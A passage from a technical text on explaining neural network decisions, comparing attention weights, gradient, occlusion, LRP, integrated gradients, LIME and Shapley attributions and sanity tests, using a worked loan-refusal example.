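The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself, while the adversary's weights usually worked poorly. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words. However, this test supports the evidence claim more than the influence claim, because it shows that the weights help another network find useful words but not how much those words influenced the original network. The weights also come from a network that had read the whole text, so their pattern may contain some information about that network's prediction.

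Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on what people want from an explanation. Some accept a plausible account, even if it doesn't describe the actual process. For them, a second account doesn't refute the first, and the right test is to ask human judges. Others want a faithful account of how the inputs led to the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversarial attention weights give these people reason for caution, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Someone who has to check a statement about a loan refusal needs a faithful account.

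### Can anyone change attention surgically?

Grimsley and colleagues reject attention as a causal explanation, using the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory. In this theory, a causal explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. To establish this, one changes the supposed cause and watches the outcome. The change must be surgical, meaning that other relevant variables stay fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, one has to hold B fixed to learn A's direct effect.

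Grimsley and colleagues argue that experiments on attention fail this condition. Attention weights are computed from earlier layers, which are part of the relevant system, so altering only the weights leaves the rest of the system in a state that doesn't match them. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations, and they recommend looking for non-causal ones, such as mathematical explanations. They also fault Jain and Wallace for treating strange weights as a sign of a bad explanation, since a real causal relationship can be unintuitive.

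The conclusion seems too strong. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the word vectors and the final layer fixed. Nothing else affects the output in their networks, so any change in the output came from the new weights. But the experiment can't show the effect of a word, because a word affects the vectors as well as the weights. To test whether "the network refused her because of the word *fell*", one has to change the word and let the network recompute everything that depends on it.

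### Attention in large language models

The experiments in this dispute used recurrent networks with one attention layer, whereas large language models have attention in every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so every pair of positions has up to 16,128 attention weights.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B falls on the marker that opens the text, a token with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The paper also describes a head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the opening marker. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head has almost no effect when it attends to the marker.

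Deleting the marker can still make a model's predictions much worse. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always first, and removing it afterwards raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. They think sinks keep information from different tokens from mixing too much, which would explain why removing a token that adds so little raises the error so much.

The size of a sink also depends on the model's design. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, but only 4.8% after the researchers added a gate that can scale down a head's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that this evidence comes from a 15-billion-parameter model and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while developers now deploy models that have other designs and process longer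 texts.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. This raised the attention to these tokens by 16–24%. If attention measured importance, the change should have affected how well the models used the preceding text. Two models showed no significant improvement, one improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and the largest got worse, though that result rests on only two runs. They verified the increase in attention only between tokens five positions apart, so the lack of an effect at longer distances may mean that attention didn't change there.

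### Calibrating the weights by removing words

A common shortcut is to average the attention weights over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) that this works poorly for some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. In their example, the model is given a report of an American football game and outputs the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gives large weights to the lengths of his three field goals, while others give them to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

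Their method learns how much to rely on each head. They blocked random sets of tokens, each token with a probability of one half, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then fitted one coefficient θ to each head, so that the score

score of a token = Σ θ_head × (attention weight from that head)

predicted these changes as well as possible. This took 2,000 texts with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, the method could score new texts without removing anything, and it did about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea for models that reason about images, with 1,152 attention features for each region of an image.

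The result of such a check can depend on how one removes words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens with the highest average attention and compared them with random sets of the same size, to see which better preserved the prediction. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the high-attention tokens beat the random ones 86.4% of the time when the remaining tokens were deleted, but 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, when they were replaced with words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figure was about 77% either way. Across seven models and four tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the verdict in 5 of 28 cases.

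Attention weights can therefore support an influence claim if someone has shown, for the same model and similar texts, that they predict how the output changes when words are removed. The claim is safer if deleting words and replacing them give similar results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the tokens that influence a statement from the sources that support it, so a high score from their method doesn't establish the evidence claim. To establish that claim, the lender would need data on whether customers whose letters contain the word repay less often. Neither the removal test nor the repayment data would show that the word was the network's motivating reason or a normative reason for refusal. Even a word that only cancels noise, as transfers do in the loan network, could pass the removal test.

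## Computing an attribution score

Several popular attribution methods give the same scores on the loan network once they share a baseline, because that network is only a weighted sum. On networks with a bend or a threshold, their scores can be very different, because the methods measure different things.

### Gradient and gradient times input

The simplest score is the gradient:

φ_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient for feature i measures how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its present value. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the features. For the loan network, the gradients are the weights, 1 and −1. They add up to 0, so they don't satisfy completeness.

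Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives a score that depends on the customer:

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The refused applicant gets 5 × 1 = 5 for inflow and 3 × (−1) = −3 for transfers, which add up to her score of 2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to how practitioners check linear models by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. Each product is how much the output would fall if that feature were reduced to zero, provided the gradient stayed the same throughout.

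In most networks, gradient-times-input scores don't add up to the output. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 10) and receives x = 10.1. Its activation is 0.1 and its gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1, about a hundred times the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) warns that this method can assign misleading importance to constants like the −10 here.

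### When the output has levelled off

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature network to show a worse failure:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. But moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1, and no other feature could have caused the increase. Researchers call this problem saturation. Gradient times input would have the same problem with a credit score that rises with income up to a cap, because it would attribute none of the score to income for anyone above the cap.

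The gradient correctly shows that a small change at x = 2 has no effect on the output, but it doesn't explain how the output got from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a property they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures what the output loses:

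φ_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by x′_i)

For the saturated function, this gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. For the refused applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline, resetting inflow from 5 to the baseline value of 4 lowers the score from 2 to 1, so inflow gets +1. Resetting transfers from 3 to 1 raises the score from 2 to 4, so transfers get −2. The two attributions add up to −1, which is her score minus the average applicant's.

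Occlusion fails when two features are present and each is sufficient for the output. Suppose another lender uses a network to refuse everyone who has missed a payment (A) or has an unpaid tax bill (B). Each feature is 1 or 0, and an output of 1 means refusal. The saturated function computes this if its input is x = A + B. An applicant with both problems has x = 2. Removing either one leaves x = 1 and the output at 1, so occlusion gives both features a score of 0. Their gradients are also 0, so both sets of scores imply that neither feature contributed to the refusal.

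The opposite error occurs when a lender refuses only people with both problems. Its network could compute ReLU(A + B − 1). Removing either problem would reverse the refusal, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the two problems together raise the output by only 1.

### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units that fed into it, then divides each unit's share among the units below, until it reaches the features. In its basic form, the share R_i of unit i is

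R_i = Σ_j ( x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ) · R_j

where x_i is the activation of unit i (or the value of feature i), w_ij is the weight from it to unit j, and R_j is the share that unit j has already received. The loan network has one step. The products are 5 and −3 and their total is 2, so inflow receives 5/2 × 2 = 5 and transfers receive −3/2 × 2 = −3.

Gradient times input gave the same numbers. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two methods match when the activation functions are made of straight pieces, as ReLUs are. Sarpong and Commey add that the units must have no constants.

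The same paper introduced DeepLIFT, which also works backward but divides up differences from a baseline. It measures how far each activation is from its value for the baseline input, so it gives the saturated function a score of 1.

DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that, for features that are never negative, amount to

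ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0), and they agree on every other non-negative input. In the first network, the unit's total rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only half as much. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1, to 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the inner unit rises from 0 to 2 and the outer unit passes on everything it receives, so the scores are 2 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that networks with identical outputs should get identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that LRP also lacks this property. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's usual rule as having it, but the calculation above uses that rule and gives the two networks different scores.

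### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to have both sensitivity and implementation invariance:

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method averages the gradient with respect to feature i along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from x′ to x. The score measures how much of the output's change came through feature i as all the features moved together from baseline to input.

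For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. For the lender who refuses on A or B, the average gradient is also 1/2, but each feature moves a distance of only 1, so each scores 1/2. The loan network's gradients are constant, so the scores against the average applicant are 1 × (5 − 4) = 1 and −1 × (3 − 1) = −2, the same as with occlusion.

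Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness, because adding up a function's rate of change along a line gives its total change. A computer can only sample points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. For a translation network they needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and using more points if they don't.

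The researchers also used the method to find faults in networks. One network, which sorted questions by type of answer, correctly associated "how many" with a numerical answer, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

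### LIME

LIME needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some features removed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, and use its coefficients as the scores.

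In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy z and the original x, σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty for using many features. The scores are the coefficients of the short weighted sum that best approximates the model near x.

The scores can change a lot depending on how LIME defines "near". For the lender who refuses on A or B, the four possible copies have both problems, only A, only B, or neither. Suppose LIME uses each copy once, with weight 1 if it has both problems, q if one is removed, and q² if both are removed. The best-fitting sum then gives each feature a score of q / (1 + q). If all four copies count equally, q is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. If q is 1/4, each gets 0.2. As q shrinks further, both scores approach zero, which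 is the score occlusion gave each feature.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing users the result.

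### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version called SHAP. The features are the players and the output is what they share:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

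Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So one can also compute the score by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when i is added.

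The two problems, A and B, can be added in two orders. If the rule is "A or B", the first problem added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each problem comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of 1/2. If the rule is "A and B", the second problem added raises the output from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2.

| Score of each feature when both hold | A or B | A and B |
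|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME with q = 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two complete methods credit both features, but they give the same scores, 0.5 and 0.5, for two different lending policies. An applicant can't tell from those scores whether paying the tax bill would be enough. The applicant can tell from the occlusion scores under either policy.

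Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree either. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two features, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the whole change of 1. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both features have moved from 0 to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

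Both methods have a uniqueness theorem behind them. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is completeness.
- Features that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.
- If v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy a shorter list of conditions, which leaves out the equal treatment of interchangeable features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies the shorter list. For A and B, that method would give all the credit to whichever problem is added last.

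Their main objection is that someone has to choose v before the theorem can apply. A network needs a number for every feature, so it has no obvious output for "only inflow is present". They show that researchers have chosen v in several ways with very different results, which in their view makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason for preferring one of them. Integrated gradients are also unique only among methods based on a single path, where no other method treats symmetric features alike. Methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values, can do so too.

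Each added feature doubles the number of feature sets, so exact calculation is usually impossible beyond about 20 features, although models built from decision trees have a fast exact method. For other models, programs sample some of the orders or sets. SmartCredit, with 100,000 inputs, would need about 100,000 runs for a single order. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces the closeness weights with weights from a particular formula based on how many features are present.

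### Choosing the baseline

The refused applicant has an inflow of 5, transfers of 3 and a score of 2. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the loan network's features the score w_i(x_i − x′_i), so the only thing left to choose is the baseline:

| Baseline | Inflow | Transfers | Baseline's score | Attribution to inflow | Attribution to transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 4 | 1 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
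| An approved applicant | 7 | 4 | 3 | −2 | +1 |
| An applicant with the same transfers | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | −3 |

When she is compared with the average applicant, her transfers appear to be the reason for refusal, and her inflow counts in her favour. When she is compared with the approved applicant in the second row, the reason appears to be that her inflow is too low, and her transfers count in her favour. Both baselines have a true income of 3 and a credit score of 3, so the gap to explain is −1 in both cases. All four rows are correct, but they compare her with different people.

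Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But a pixel that is black in the actual image then gets a score of zero, even if the network relied on it being black. "No signal" is also hard to define for a loan, because a customer with no inflow and no transfers is very unusual.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. If an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what she can change, the lender can pick a baseline that shares her age and other fixed features. Those features then score zero, leaving only features she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma. The same choice could hide discrimination, because a baseline that shares the applicant's sex always gives sex a score of zero, however the network uses it.

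When no single baseline stands out, one suggestion is to average the scores over many. This makes the result less arbitrary but may produce a comparison that suits nobody's question. Averaging the first two rows gives −0.5 for each feature, from which the applicant would conclude that inflow and transfers hurt her equally.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

SHAP usually compares a customer with a whole population. To compute v for a set S of known features, it averages the output over possible values of the others, in one of two ways:

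interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]  
conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

E stands for the average. The interventional version fills in the missing features with values from all customers, while the conditional version uses only customers who share the known values.

Suppose only the applicant's transfers of 3 are known. The average inflow of all customers is 4, so the interventional output is 4 − 3 = 1. But customers who transfer 3 have higher inflows, averaging 3 + 3 = 6, so the conditional output is 6 − 3 = 3. If only her inflow of 5 is known, the interventional output is 5 − 1 = 4. For the conditional output, we assume that income and transfers vary in the same way around their averages. On average, half of her extra inflow is then income, so the output is 3.5.

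| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output, nothing known | 3 | 3 |
| Output, inflow known | 4 | 3.5 |
| Output, transfers known | 1 | 3 |
| Output, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of inflow | +1 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of transfers | −2 | −0.75 |

The sign for inflow changes because an inflow of 5 is high for customers in general but low for someone who transfers 3.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) object to the conditional version with an even simpler case. Two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the network outputs the first and ignores the second. An example would be a lender that reads only one of two credit agencies' reports when the reports are always identical. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, and this 1/2 is divided between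 the features. The interventional version gives all of it to the first feature. The conditional version gives each feature 1/4, because learning either one reveals the other and so raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The second feature gets this score even though changing it would never change the output.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version confuses how setting an input affects the network's output with what observing that input reveals about the other inputs. The inputs cause the output, regardless of any causal relationship between the customers' real incomes and debts. An explanation of the network should therefore set the known inputs and leave the others as they were, which gives the interventional formula.

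Sundararajan and Najmi warn that if a network ignores a certain feature, as regulators require, a conditional score may still make it look as if the network uses that feature. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. They also found that the conditional version depends heavily on how much data there is. If no other customer has exactly the applicant's inflow or exactly her transfers, only the applicant herself matches either value, so knowing either one takes the output straight from 3 to 2, and both features get −0.5. Counting customers with similar values helps, but somebody has to decide how similar they must be.

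The usual argument for the conditional version is that the interventional one runs the network on impossible inputs. For example, if a customer with an inflow of 2 and no transfers is given the applicant's transfers of 3, this customer has moved more money into the account than arrived there. The loan network gives this customer a score of −1. Such inputs do little harm in a linear network, but a network with many layers may give meaningless outputs for them because its training data included no such customers. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) names this as an important difference between the versions and decomposes the Shapley value in a way that combines them.

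Defenders of the conditional version can also reject the rule that an ignored feature must get zero. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the rule for explanations that depend on the data as well as the model. Under the restated rule, a feature must get zero only if it affects neither the model's output nor how likely the input is. The second credit report does affect how likely the input is, because the two agencies never disagree, so it need not get zero.

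In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional scores, which are true to the model, for questions about a particular bank's model, and conditional scores, which are true to the data, for using a model to learn about the world. They ran an experiment for each case.

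In the first, they trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. However, this result is close to automatic, because in a model of this kind a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in the log odds of default when the feature moves from its average to its actual value, and the test reverses that change. The test also changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone, which the refused applicant could not do by moving less money between her accounts.

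For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those genes and some noise. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because conditional scores gave credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers used a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

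Chen and colleagues suggest that giving credit to features a model ignores can help in checking for bias. They trained a model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, without giving it their body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use. A regulator could use the same method to look for signs that a model relies on stand-ins for a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues note that simply calculating the correlations can also reveal stand-ins.

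The interventional version is better for the influence claim, as long as the network behaves sensibly on the artificial inputs. The conditional version doesn't necessarily settle the evidence claim. In the loan example, it gives transfers a score of −0.75, three times the size of inflow's, although transfers alone don't predict repayment. It is "true to the data" in that it accounts for how the features vary together, but that doesn't show which of them predict the target.

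The name SHAP is used for both the conditional and the interventional versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard but says the distribution it needs is usually unknown. Sarpong and Commey instead recommend interventional scores as the default for tree-based models of tabular data.

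### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. The first item is the model and the exact output that the scores explain. Suppose the bank explains the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, instead of the credit score. Measured against the average applicant, the Shapley values change from +1 to 0 for inflow and from −2 to −1 for transfers, because changing the average applicant's inflow to 5 does not affect her approval, but changing her transfers to 3 leads to a refusal. Measured against the approved applicant with an inflow of 7 and transfers of 4, the values are −1 for inflow and 0 for transfers.

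The second item is what counts as a feature. If the bank merged inflow and transfers into a single feature called "account activity", that feature would score −1 against either baseline, and the disagreement would no longer be visible. A report should also say whether anyone removed the scores' signs, rescaled the scores or left out small ones before displaying them.

The next items on the checklist are the baseline or reference population, the rule for filling in absent features, the path or sampling method, the axioms the method satisfies, and the precision of the calculation, including the number of samples or steps and the random seed. The last three items concern evidence: whether randomising the network's weights changes the scores, how well the scores do on a measure of faithfulness or stability, and which known failures might apply.

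For the refused applicant, "transfers: −2" leaves out nearly all of this. A usable statement would be: "These are exactly calculated interventional Shapley values for the credit score before the 2.5 cut-off, with inflow and transfers as separate features in thousands a month. Compared with the average applicant, who has an inflow of 4 and transfers of 1, inflow raised the score by 1 and transfers lowered it by 2."

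## Testing whether a score tracks the network

An attribution score can be calculated exactly and still mislead people about what the network does. For the lender who refuses anyone with a missed payment or an unpaid tax bill, each problem gets a Shapley value of 0.5 when both are present. An applicant might conclude that paying the tax bill would get her halfway to approval, but the lender would still refuse her because of the missed payment. Anyone testing a score first has to decide what it should predict.

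### Agreement and validity

Many definitions of faithfulness only ask informally that an explanation reflect the network's actual reasoning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace this with two conditions that people can check. Agreement means that the scores correctly predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, then every intervention in the set must satisfy

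|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance. Validity means that the network's training covered the kind of input that the intervention produces.

The refused applicant's transfers score is −2 against the average applicant, so lowering her transfers from 3 to 1 should raise the output by 2. The output does rise by that amount, from 2 to 4. The test is also valid, because a customer with an inflow of 5 and transfers of 1 could exist. Setting her inflow to 0 and leaving her transfers at 3 would not be a valid test, because nobody can move money into an account that received nothing.

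Whether scores agree with the network can depend on which interventions are tested. When the applicant has both a missed payment and a tax bill, the Shapley values correctly predict that removing both problems lowers the output by 1, but they wrongly predict a fall of 0.5 for removing one. The occlusion scores, 0 and 0, correctly predict no change for removing one problem but miss the fall of 1 for removing both. No pair of scores is right about every removal, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. The best compromise is 1/3 each, which is off by 1/3 for every removal. If the tolerance is below 1/3, no explanation that adds up one number per feature is faithful to this decision.

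An attribution score can agree with human judgement without tracking the network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022) that a doctor and a network can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. The network might, for instance, use a watermark that a cancer hospital prints on its X-rays. An explanation that highlighted the tumour would then be plausible to the doctor but unfaithful to the network.

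### Randomising the network

If a score describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are images that show each pixel's attribution score.

For the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are random,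 it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps changed substantially, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to draw a coarser picture. Maps from Guided Backprop, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, appeared not to change.

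Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this last result. Guided Backprop is insensitive to the weights in the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers does distort its maps. They add that the map from a completely randomised network still looks very similar to the input image, and that their overall findings stand.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But when the signs were ignored, the correlation stayed higher, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The loan network shows how this can happen. Suppose random weights of 0.7 and 0.9 replace the trained weights of 1 and −1. With the average applicant as the baseline, the integrated gradients change from +1 and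 −2 to 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The sign for transfers has flipped, but transfers still have the larger score because the applicant differs more from the baseline in transfers than in inflow. Similarly, if an image contains a white digit on a black background, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values will show the digit whatever the weights are.

A network's architecture can also create structure in a saliency map. Image networks usually apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. In a one-layer network like this, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that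 marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. A reader who sees a bird's outline in a map may therefore wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test with more methods on another image network, VGG-16. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some versions of LRP were also insensitive to the weights in the higher layers. PatternNet and PatternAttribution were among the best methods on Wilming and colleagues' suppressor benchmark, so a method can find the informative pixels in a data set and still miss much of what a particular network does with them.

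Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If the maps for a random network and the trained network both highlight the digit, both may be right, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where a trained network has to use an unexpected part of the image. In one, half the digits had their bottom half missing, and the network had to identify the incomplete images. In another, each image contained two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps of the paired photographs highlighted the correct one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too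 weak to distinguish between methods. However, they compared networks that differed in all their layers, so their result is compatible with the finding that Guided Backprop is insensitive to the higher layers.

A map might also change simply because random weights make the gradients noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests this explanation, and reports that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. The plain gradient passes the test even though it gives 0 to both of the problems that got the applicant refused. Failure on the network one wants to explain is a good reason to stop using a method there, but if the method passes, one still needs to check whether the high-scoring features matter.

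### Deleting features

The most direct way to find out is to remove the features with the highest scores and see how much the output changes. Researchers call this comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the opposite test, which keeps only the top features and checks whether the output survives:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)  
sufficiency = f(x) − f(top features only)

A good explanation of a high output has a large value for comprehensiveness and a value near zero for sufficiency.

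In the loan example, transfers have the largest score and pass both tests. Resetting them to the average applicant's value reverses the refusal, but resetting her inflow and leaving transfers unchanged does not.

Zhou and colleagues point out that deletion, like occlusion, fails when either of two features is enough on its own. The sufficiency test gives the right answer for the lender who refuses people with either problem, because each problem alone leads to refusal. For the lender who refuses only people with both problems, deletion gives the right answer, but the sufficiency test fails because neither problem is sufficient alone.

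The more general difficulty is that removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy because the network was not trained on such images, not because it lost information it needed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. The original network did badly mainly because its training had not included such images.

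A deletion test on the original network mixes two effects, the loss of information and the strangeness of the altered image. In one test, removing the pixels that a random ranking put first ruined the network's accuracy, even though the ranking used no information about the network. A checker should at least compare the drop in accuracy from removing the top-scored features with the drop from removing the same number of random features.

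### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It has four steps:

1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10% or 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method did at finding informative pixels.

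They tested 18 ways of computing scores on three collections of images and trained five networks for each altered data set. Some results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are:

| How the 90% of pixels to remove were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
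| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

The three basic attribution methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for several copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, brought no improvement.

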